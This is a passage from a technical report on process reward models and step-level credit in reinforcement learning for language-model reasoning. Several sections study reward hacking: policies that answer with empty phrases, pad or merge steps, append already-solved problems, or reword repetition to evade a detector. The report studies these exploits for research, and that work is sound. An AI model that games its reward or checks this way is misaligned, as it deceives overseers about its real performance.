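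Comparing two ways of crediting a step shows why. The first gives every step in the rollout the final outcome minus V₀, which is roughly what GRPO does before it divides by the standard deviation. The second gives each step its own change in V. The outcome, averaged over all the ways the policy might continue from step t, equals Vₜ. Subtracting a number that was fixed before the policy chose the step doesn't change the average update. Both methods therefore push the policy in the same direction on average, but the second is much less noisy. D's first two steps get −0.75 each under the first method, and +0.125 and 0 under the second.

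In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how much this noise matters. They started from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict V. VinePPO instead estimates V at each step from nine continuations sampled from the current policy. The policy does not train on these continuations.

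Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the value network could pick the best of five possible next steps, after estimating the true V at many points from 256 continuations each. For most of the training run, the network did little better than chance. They also found that most steps barely change V, so a reward spread evenly over a rollout goes mostly to steps that made little difference.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH, with a 1.1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model. Its iterations took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated V, so the results are good evidence that more precise step credit speeds up learning, even when the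 training goal stays the same. But the responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, and sampling from every step would take far more computation for the long solutions that current reasoning models write.

### Measuring progress with a different model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wanted step rewards that would add information, and they point out that the policy's own progress cannot do this. If a trainer adds α times the policy's own advantage to the outcome signal, the average update becomes 1 + α times as large but keeps the same direction. On a problem that the policy almost never solves, V is close to zero after every step, so there is hardly any progress to reward.

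Their solution is to measure progress with a separate model, called the prover. The credit for a step is

V_policy(after) + α × [V_prover(after) − V_prover(before)]

The prover's chance of reaching a correct answer must differ between the policy's good steps and its bad ones. It doesn't if the prover is so weak that it fails after any step, or so strong that it succeeds even after a mistake. One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right, which turns a chance of V into 1 − (1 − V)^K. The table shows the progress that would be measured with such provers for two steps.

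| Policy's own V, before and after | Progress under the policy | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, then 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.30, then 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |

Both provers triple the signal on the hard problem, but the best-of-32 prover almost eliminates it on the easier one. When Setlur and colleagues used such provers to guide a search over steps with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

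They also proved a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's progress across the steps the policy might take, and with the average product of the prover's progress and the policy's own. A prover is therefore useful if it separates the steps clearly without ranking them in the opposite order from the policy, even if it isn't better at solving problems. The proof assumes exact values and a simplified update, so the bound can guide the choice of prover but doesn't guarantee improvement in real training.

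Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own immediate progress under the prover. If each step instead received credit for all the prover's progress from that point on, the total would telescope to the outcome minus a baseline, and the choice of prover would have no effect on the average update. Crediting only immediate progress lets the choice of prover affect training, but the shaping theorem then no longer guarantees that the goal stays the same. Suppose that, from the same starting point, one step gives the policy a 60% chance of success and the prover 20%, while another gives them 50% and 40%. With α = 5, the second step gets more credit, although the policy is more likely to succeed after the first.

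The experiments used α = 5 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and α = 3 for the 9-billion-parameter one, and a trained model predicted the prover's progress. On MATH, both models scored more than 7 percentage points higher than the same models trained on outcomes alone, and they learned about six times as fast. The 2-billion model was the best prover for both, even though each policy soon surpassed it. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, which suggests that rewarding good steps in failed attempts helps exploration.

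Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's V itself. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that gets rewarded without making progress because it leaves a capable prover's chances high. Three of the four sample answers they print end with a wrong final answer. That opening step gets approximately zero under the progress reward.

### Step rewards from two language models

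All these methods need continuations, either during training or to train a model that predicts V. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step rewards from complete solutions labelled only as right or wrong. Their implicit PRM consists of two copies of a language model. The reference model, π_ref, stays frozen, and training changes the other, π_φ. The score of a complete solution y is

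r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a constant. Training adjusts π_φ so that a high score predicts a right answer and a low score a wrong one, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no labels. As a result, π_φ tends to assign more probability than π_ref to solutions that look correct.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score therefore splits into one term per token, and the terms within a step add up to a step reward:

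r(step t) = β log [π_φ(step t | everything before it) / π_ref(step t | everything before it)]

Suppose π_φ gives a probability of 0.6 to A's third step, the observation that 15 is in both lists, and π_ref gives it 0.3. With β = 0.05, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about +0.035. If π_φ gives D's third step 0.1 and π_ref gives it 0.4, the reward is about −0.069.

These are progress rewards of a kind. Let qₜ be the sum of the step rewards up to step t, and consider all the ways in which π_ref might finish the solution from there. If we average the ratio π_φ(y)/π_ref(y) over these endings, π_ref's probabilities for the endings cancel and π_φ's probabilities for them sum to 1. Only the ratio for the partial solution remains, which gives

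qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

So qₜ is an average of the final scores over possible continuations, with extra weight on the high ones. It lies between their plain mean (a soft label) and their maximum (a hard label), close to the mean when β is large and close to the maximum when β is small. Each step's reward is qₜ − qₜ₋₁, so the rewards add up to the score of the whole solution.

This identity holds for any pair of language models, even a pair that nobody has trained to recognise correct answers. It guarantees that the step rewards agree with the model's final scores, but not that those scores are accurate for every possible continuation. It also forces the average score of π_ref's own solutions to be zero or lower, even on a problem that π_ref always solves, so we cannot read the scores as calibrated chances of success. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes the related criticism that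 training fits the score of a whole solution, but the trainer then uses the model to score partial ones.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, reward models chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems written by three different language models. The cross-entropy version averaged 48.4% accuracy, and a version trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions averaged 50.4%. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, following the Math-Shepherd method on the same data, averaged 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation to develop as the cross-entropy version. Adding Monte Carlo step labels to the implicit PRM did not help. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they built the reward models from, already averaged 45.8% when it scored solutions by its own probabilities. The experiments also tested only how well the models select solutions, which is little evidence of how well they locate errors.

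### PRIME: updating the step rewards during training

An implicit PRM is well suited to reinforcement learning because every new rollout comes with the only label it needs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used this to build PRIME, which trains the policy and the PRM together. Both start as copies of the same model. In each round, PRIME

- samples four rollouts for each of 256 problems and checks the final answers;
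- drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard;
- scores every token of the remaining rollouts with the implicit PRM, then trains the PRM on the new outcomes;
- updates the policy using the sum of a step-reward term and an outcome term.

The outcome term compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other three. For the step-reward term, PRIME subtracts the other rollouts' average token reward from each token's reward, then sums the results from each token to the end of the rollout. Subtracting a baseline from every token makes the total depend on length, as it does under group normalisation. When the other rollouts' average is negative, an extra token with zero reward raises the rollout's total.

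The main experiment started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on worked solutions, which averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. PRIME scored 5 points higher on MATH-500, but both models scored 20.0% on AIME 2024. PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% of the steps, and its benchmark average rose to 43.9% after 592 steps.

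Cui and colleagues argue that updating the PRM on the policy's latest rollouts prevents reward hacking, because the policy cannot keep exploiting a mistake in a fixed scorer. In their comparison, a PRM updated during training outperformed a fixed one. But the updates can only correct mistakes that show up in final answers. If a faulty style of reasoning reliably leads to right answers, every update will train the PRM to score it highly.

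### Probing the policy for the known answer

Because the trainer has the answer key, it can measure progress with less compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, stop a rollout after each segment, append the correct answer and read off the probability that the policy assigns to it. Each segment's reward is the change in this probability since the previous segment. The method takes one extra pass through each rollout and needs no continuations or second model. The trainer multiplies the change by 1.2 and adds the result to the difference between the rollout's outcome reward and the group average.

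This probability measures how likely the policy is to give the answer immediately, while V measures how likely it is to reach the answer if it keeps working. A step that sets up the right equation may greatly increase V, but the probability of giving the answer immediately may hardly change until the policy solves the equation.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks | Average tokens per solution |
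|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 41.0% | 3,772 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO-VPS | 43.6% | 3,355 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 51.2% | 3,620 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO with a separate PRM | 52.0% | 3,791 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO-VPS | 52.3% | 3,121 |

The accuracy gains are modest. AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, accounts for about 2 of the smaller model's 2.6-point gain, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. Solutions shortened more consistently, as we would expect if segments that make no progress receive no extra reward. In the same tests, the released PRIME model averaged 50.1%, slightly below the GRPO baseline, although its training data and starting point differed.

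Marginal information gain, another recent method, rewards a step only when it raises the policy's belief in the answer above its previous high. The total reward is then the highest belief reached minus the initial one, so a policy cannot gain reward by making a mistake and undoing it. If we apply this rule to the values of V in the first table, D's first step receives 0.125 and its other three receive nothing. This removes the penalty of 0.75 on the step that ruined the solution.

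Conditional Reward Modeling gets a telescoping reward in another way. It expresses the chance that a solution is correct as a product in which each factor is the chance that a step doesn't go wrong, given that no earlier step did. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per step. Because no factor exceeds 1, no term can be positive, and adding steps never increases the total.

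### The step credit already present in GRPO

Outcome-only GRPO already gives some step-level credit without any added rewards. When several rollouts begin with the same tokens, the update sums their gradient contributions for those tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that this is equivalent to giving each shared stretch its own reward, equal to the average outcome of the rollouts that pass through it. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of V that uses the group's own rollouts as continuations.

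The table shows the hidden step rewards for the four rollouts from the start of the report, again assuming that shared steps have identical wording.

| Step | Rollouts that share it | Average outcome | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | A, B, C, D | 1/2 | 0 |
| Multiples of 5 sum to 50 | A, C, D | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 20, sum 35 | B | 1 | +1 |
| 15 is in both lists, so subtract it once | A, C | 1/2 | 0 |
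| Nothing is counted twice | D | 0 | −1 |

GRPO therefore penalises D's false step more than the sound third step in A and C. The proof assumes that the trainer makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and that it weights every token in the group equally.

How much step credit this provides depends on how much the rollouts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with groups of six rollouts, and found that at least two rollouts shared an opening in 99.8% of groups. That figure overstates the effect, because it would include a group where two rollouts share only their first word. Once a rollout diverges from all the others, every later token gets the plain outcome reward. The overlap grew during training as the policy's solutions became more alike. But if every rollout in a group is wrong, every average is zero and there is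 still no signal.

The analysis also revealed a flaw in GRPO, which multiplies the push on a shared stretch by the number of rollouts that contain it. The correct list of multiples of 5 has an advantage of only −1/3, but three rollouts contain it, so the total push is −1. Sullivan and Koller's correction, λ-GRPO, divides by that number. In our example, this reduces the push against the correct list to −1/3 but does not reverse it.

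Across two small models, two training settings and five benchmarks, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. The distilled Qwen model's average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in the other. Individual results are uncertain, with a standard error of about 9 points on AIME 2024. Sullivan and Koller take their findings as a reason to doubt that GRPO needs separate step rewards. VinePPO's advantage over GRPO suggests that such rewards can help, since VinePPO obtains the same kind of estimate at every step, including steps that no other rollout shares.

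### Progress is not validity

A progress reward credits any step that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In rollout B, the largest reward goes to the false third step, because it cancels the earlier mistake. Both rollouts start from the same V₀ and end at 1, so the rewards in each add up to 0.25. Progress rewards can change how credit is divided among a rollout's steps, but they cannot give A a higher total than B.

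A guess can receive even more reward. If a policy stuck on a hard problem writes "the answer is probably 98", V may jump almost to 1, and the guess receives nearly all the available reward for progress. The same happens if the answer has leaked into the prompt and the policy copies it. Any derivation that follows receives almost no reward, because V can barely rise further. GRPO-VPS is especially vulnerable to this, since stating the answer directly increases the probability that the method measures.

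Progress and validity often go together. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, segments that lowered the probability of the right answer often contained made-up claims, repetition or unhelpful detours. This supports treating a drop in that probability as a warning sign, but it does not show that segments with positive rewards were sound. Setlur and colleagues do not claim that rewarded steps are sound. They argue that step rewards should serve the final answer, and that a model may need to take trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find it.

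Sound steps can also go unrewarded. When a policy checks a correct result by a second method, V usually doesn't change, so the check gets no reward, even though it may be the most useful step for a reader deciding whether to trust the answer.

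## What happens when a model is trained to maximise step scores?

A PRM that ranks finished solutions well can still be a poor training target. The solutions it ranks usually come from a policy that has never trained on its scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new solutions and the trainer reinforces those that score highest, whatever the reason for their scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this tends to go wrong. Early in training, high scores usually go with good work. Further optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that are rare in the scoring model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The policy is then reward hacking, meaning that its score rises but its work does not improve.

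### How the rule for combining scores shapes the exploit

A trainer has to combine many step scores into one quantity to maximise, and the rule for combining them largely determines which exploit increases the reward. In an invented example, a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1. It gives 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 to the steps of rollout A, which correctly reaches 98, and 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.10 to those of rollout D, which reaches 113 by adding 15 twice, because 15 is in both lists. It also gives 0.99 to any step with too little content to be wrong, such as a restatement of the question.

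| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A (correct) | 3.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Rollout D (wrong) | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Rollout D with six restatements of the question | 8.14 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| One sentence promising to solve the problem | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing the scores rewards adding steps, as happens when each step earns V itself, and the padded version of D earns over twice as much as the correct solution. (If most scores are negative, a sum has the opposite effect and rewards the policy for stopping early.) Taking the mean rewards adding easy steps, which dilute the bad ones. Thirty restatements would lift D's mean above A's. No additional step, padding or otherwise, can raise a minimum or a product, so the safest response under those rules has almost no content. The empty promise scores higher than the correct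 solution under every rule except the sum.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that when a PRM's step scores were summed, a policy could collect a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. It proposes two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip caps the reward for each step. Delta replaces each step's score with the difference between neighbouring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel in the total, as they do with a progress reward. Normalising the PRM's scores across the group, as *DeepSeekMath* does, made training unstable.

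DeepSeek's report on R1 lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The team had dropped them partly because it feared such exploits. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that PRMs have a clearer advantage in choosing among answers than in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They point out that researchers often judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step when they use a PRM to choose among solutions, but add up the scores when they train on the same PRM.

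In ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the credit for step t is the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Their method, PURE, uses the minimum. If w is the worst step of the solution, then

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because each of them contributed to that score. Later steps get nothing, since they cannot change the minimum score.

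To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum but reweight the scores first:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Low scores get large weights. As the constant T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step keeps its full score and the others drop to zero, so the new rewards sum to the lowest score. The main experiments used T = 0.1.

A training example shows the difference. The policy had to rotate one complex number around another, and it wrote three steps of planning followed by six steps of calculation containing errors. The PRM scored the planning highly and gave the wrong calculations negative scores. Under the sum, the planning steps received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six calculation steps received negative credit. An update on these credits teaches the policy to plan but not to calculate. Under the minimum (with T = 1 in this illustration),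 all nine steps received negative credit, and the largest penalty, −0.32, fell on the first wrong step.

Cheng and colleagues observed this effect of the sum during training. One policy answered a trigonometry problem in seven steps, each with a heading, and described which identities to use but never substituted any numbers.

They trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of this training used only PRM scores, another used only verified answers, and a third used PRM scores on every problem plus verified answers on a random tenth of them. Both versions with PRM scores used the minimum. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

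| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Verified answers only | PRM, with verified answers on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to maximise the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%. Adding verified answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Policies trained to maximise the minimum step score reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as those trained on verified answers, in roughly 30% as many training steps.

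These are good results for a PRM, but two details weaken them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed method's 5-point advantage over verified answers comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved nine more of the 40 problems. The average difference on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. The gains on the other two policies are smaller but do not depend on AMC. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, so these results do not show what happened later to the policies trained on the PRM alone.

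All of those policies eventually hacked the reward. In the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this began around step 270, when the PRM's reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had started to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. We would expect this exploit when the reward depends on the minimum step score. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it cannot give a harmless opening a lower score when no solution follows.

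Another exploit came from the baseline that the trainer subtracts from each reward. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other rollouts' average step reward at every step, so if two solutions had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. Because their software split steps at blank lines, the policy stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into a single very long step. Subtracting the baseline per token, and dividing it by the maximum permitted length instead of the actual length, removed this incentive.

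The experiments show that a plain sum of correctness scores is a bad training target, but not that every sum of step rewards is. PRIME and GRPO-VPS, described in the previous section, both add up step rewards and trained without such a collapse. However, their rewards measure changes, and both methods also check the final answer of every rollout.

### Testing what PRMs respond to

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring models more directly, using the 7-billion-parameter Alibaba PRM that had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and PRMs from another developer, Skywork. They rated each solution by the lowest step score the Alibaba PRM gave it, because that model was trained to find the first error. With the Skywork PRMs they used the last step's score, because those models estimate the chance of success.

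They first edited solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the scores changed. GPT-4o made the edits and checked them, and the researchers inspected those that changed a score by more than 0.5. A good PRM's scores should stay the same when only the wording changes, but change substantially when a solution no longer fits its question or contains a false assumption.

| Edit | Average change, Alibaba 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
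|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption into the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs passed the wording tests. Alibaba's PRM detected most changed numbers and many unfounded assumptions, though a substantial share of the solutions with such assumptions kept their high scores. The assumptions hardly affected the scores from Skywork's PRM. The result for unrelated questions is unclear. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's PRM usually penalised the mismatch and Alibaba's usually missed it, but the averages they report differ slightly in the opposite direction.

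The most surprising result is in the last row, where removing the question barely changed the Alibaba PRM's scores. Each step of a solution can follow from the one before even when the solution answers the wrong question. A PRM can therefore be fairly good at checking validity even if its scores depend little on whether the reasoning fits the facts given.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for text that raises a flawed solution's score when added to it. They found that the smallest PRM was highly vulnerable to such additions and the two larger ones were much more resistant.

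### Training on the PRM's score alone

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using a PRM's score as the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The trained model wrote elaborate but faulty solutions.

With the Alibaba PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM's ability to detect errors didn't prevent this, because the sentence contains no errors. Cheng and colleagues had found nearly the same exploit with a different PRM and larger policies. Both groups scored solutions by their worst step, so this scoring rule seems to matter more here than the particular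 PRM.

To find out what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Rewording keeps the mathematical content, so any reward lost must have depended on style.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions reworded | 0.472 |

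Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording then lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the rest to content.

This result can be reconciled with the editing test, where rewording changed almost nothing. The solutions in that test came from models that had never trained against the PRM, so they would have contained phrases it favoured only by chance. A policy trained against the PRM can learn to use such phrases everywhere, so a PRM can pass a test on ordinary solutions and still reward style during training. The two tests also used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, and the smaller one may be more sensitive to wording in general. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions in the same way would have distinguished between these explanations.

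The other 57% remained after the rewording, but that is not evidence of better reasoning either, because rewording a faulty argument does not correct it.

These runs are strong evidence that a PRM's score can rise without any gain in accuracy, but weak evidence about how often step rewards help. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solves almost no AIME problems, so there was little accuracy to gain, and Tiwari and colleagues report no run rewarded for verified answers to show how much gain was possible. On the easier MATH problems that Cheng and colleagues used, the policies improved for a few hundred training steps before they began reward hacking.

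### Training on a judge that never sees the answer

In *ScalePRM*, researchers at UCLA, Amazon and New York University report the most successful training run in this group. Their judge is a PRM that writes out its assessment, and they trained it without an answer key. They collected eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times. For each step, they took a majority vote of the 16 verdicts. They kept one written check per solution that agreed with the vote on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write similar checks.

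The best judge trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from a single check. Showing the checking model the correct answer produced a slightly worse judge, at 66.4. The developers explain that knowing the answer biases the checker towards approving flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and rejecting sound ones when it is wrong. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote agreed with them on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

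They next used the judge to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, again without an answer key, and tried four reward formulas. In each, the judge marks every step right or wrong, then gives the whole solution a verdict y of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

- The verdict reward is simply y.
- The step-augmented reward is 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y, where k of the solution's n steps are right.
- Selective advantage starts from the verdict reward's advantage and sets it to zero on every step where the two judgments disagree: steps marked wrong in a solution with a positive advantage, and steps marked right in one with a negative advantage.
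- The global step reward adds 0.8 times the verdict reward's advantage to 0.2 times the step rewards, normalised and summed from the current step to the end. In a solution with K steps, a right step is worth 1/K and a wrong one −1/K.

Selective advantage addresses the problem in rollout C, where ordinary GRPO penalises three sound steps for the error in the fourth. If the judge rejects C and marks only the last step wrong, selective advantage keeps the −1 on that step and gives the other three zero. If the judge accepts rollout B but marks as wrong the step that omits 15 from the multiples of 5, that step gets zero instead of +1. The rule removes the penalty from sound steps in a rejected solution but never rewards them.

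### Three exploits against the judge

The policy found a way to exploit every one of these formulas when its developers left out a safeguard.

Under the verdict reward, the policy learned to append problems that it had already solved. One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The policy answered 2.5 (the correct answer is 204), then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, which the problem had not asked for. The judge assessed the matrix problem and awarded 1.0. With judges that check each step, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to near zero. With a judge that gives only an overall verdict, the same thing happened after about 400 training steps. The developers stopped it by giving zero reward to any response that did not contain exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

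The step-augmented reward led to step inflation. The solution to a problem about number bases grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270, with single additions spread over several lines. If each version has one wrong step and the judge accepts both, the shorter earns a reward of 0.979 and the longer 0.990. GRPO magnifies this small difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If half the rollouts earn 0.979 and half earn 0.990, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had succeeded. When the judge gives every rollout in a group the same verdict, the model can learn only from differences in the share of correct steps.

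Selective advantage also led to step inflation when the developers did not penalise the number of steps. As solutions grew longer, the judge struggled to assess them and marked few steps as wrong. The formula then makes little difference to accepted solutions, because nearly all their steps keep their positive advantage. The effect on rejected solutions is worse. Steps marked right in a rejected solution get zero advantage, so a long wrong solution is not penalised at all if the judge cannot find the error.

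The global step reward had the opposite effect, leading the policy to merge its whole solution into one step. If we ignore normalisation, four correct steps earn ¼ each. Adding each step's reward to those of the steps after it gives the first step 1, the second ¾, the third ½ and the last ¼. If the same text is a single step, every token gets 1.

### Why the judge beat verified answers

The best policy trained on the judge's scores averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on verified answers and 34.5% for the policy before reinforcement learning. It was ahead on all six, though by only one problem on each of the two AIME sets. Averaging over 16 attempts per problem gives a similar gap, about 45% against 41%. A coin-flip reward produced no improvement, so not just any reward would have helped this policy.

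That result uses the verdict reward, not selective advantage, so the policy never received separate credit for its steps. The step judgments could affect the result only by influencing the verdict the judge wrote after them. A comparison on three of the benchmarks suggests that the written explanations accounted for most of the effect.

| What the judge writes | Policy's average accuracy on three benchmarks |
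|---|---|
| Only a verdict on the solution | 33.5% |
| A verdict on each step, then on the solution | 34.0% |
| An explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the solution | 41.1% |

Judging each step without explaining why worked hardly better than giving one overall verdict. When the judge explained its reasoning, selective advantage reached 44.0% on the same three benchmarks, the global step reward did about as well as the plain verdict, and the step-augmented reward scored lowest. Selective advantage may therefore add something to a good verdict, but the developers do not report its results on all six benchmarks.

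The judge, though fallible, may have beaten the answer key because it can reject a right answer with bad reasoning. Another possible explanation is that its training labels came from a model more than four times the size of the policy, so the reward may pass on some of the larger model's knowledge. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and they measure only final answers, so we don't know whether the policy's steps became sounder.

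Using a majority vote directly as the reward worked much worse. When the developers rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common answer among its own 16 attempts, it did as well as training on verified answers for about 150 training steps, then learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The vote used to train the judge came from a separate model and stayed fixed, so the policy could not influence it.

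### Step rewards that taught nothing

Step rewards can also fail without hacking. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two artificial tasks. One task is to calculate the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. The other is to determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. About half of the problems have no valid derivation, and the model should detect this.

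None of the many step rewards they tried gave a useful learning signal with any model on either task. They split the reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers, and either rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately or blended the two rewards. The scores came from a model judge, the policy's own uncertainty, or a rule that compared intermediate values with the known ones.

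The rule's failure is notable because a program that compares values with known ones is much harder to exploit than a PRM. The tasks were also very hard for the models. On the price task, all three models trained with outcome-only GRPO learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for exactly half of the problems. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of rollouts raised accuracy on this task to between 61% and 99%. The models seem to have needed to see a correct derivation more than they needed scores for their failed ones. But Liu, Dhole and colleagues give no figures for the step rewards, so we cannot tell whether the designs were close to working.

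### What protected the stable runs

The table lists the runs that used a PRM or a judge, along with any check that the scoring model did not perform itself.

| Source | What the trainer rewarded | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sum of step scores | None, or answers on 10% of problems | Collapse at step 25 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum step score | None | Higher accuracy, then empty replies from about step 270 |
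| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum step score | Answers on 10% of problems | Stable, with the highest accuracy |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Last step's score | None | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 3–4% |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Minimum step score | None | One empty sentence |
| *ScalePRM* | Judge's verdict | None | Appended problems, accuracy near zero |
| *ScalePRM* | Judge's verdict | Format rules | Stable, ahead of verified answers |
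| *ScalePRM* | 60% verdict, 40% share of right steps | Format rules | Step inflation |

Both stable runs limited how much a policy could gain by changing the number of steps, and both had an independent check. Neither safeguard was enough alone. Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed even with verified answers, and training on the minimum score without verified answers led the policy to give empty replies.

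The independent checks differ in how many exploits they can catch. The format rules in *ScalePRM* block one exploit the developers had already seen, and longer training might produce another. An answer check catches any exploit that makes the final answer wrong, including ones nobody has thought of. Answers for only a tenth of the problems were sufficient. Cheng and colleagues chose those problems at random, so the policy presumably could not distinguish the problems on which an empty reply would be penalised.

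Some trainers give the final answer even more weight. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that gives 1.0 for a correct final answer regardless of the steps. Step scores count only when the answer is wrong, and a solution that goes in circles without reaching the answer loses 0.3. Padding a correct solution therefore adds no reward, but rollout B still gets the same reward as A. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, classifies correct answers reached through incorrect steps as a form of reward hacking.

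Checking final answers can even reinforce an exploit. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, training with the minimum step reward and verified answers stayed stable for 360 training steps. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions ended in the right answer, so the verifier marked them correct. Accuracy collapsed four training steps later. The researchers tried using a program that measured repeated text to mark such solutions wrong, but the policy switched to repeating itself in different words, which the program could not detect.

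## What changes when steps are paid only if the final answer is right?

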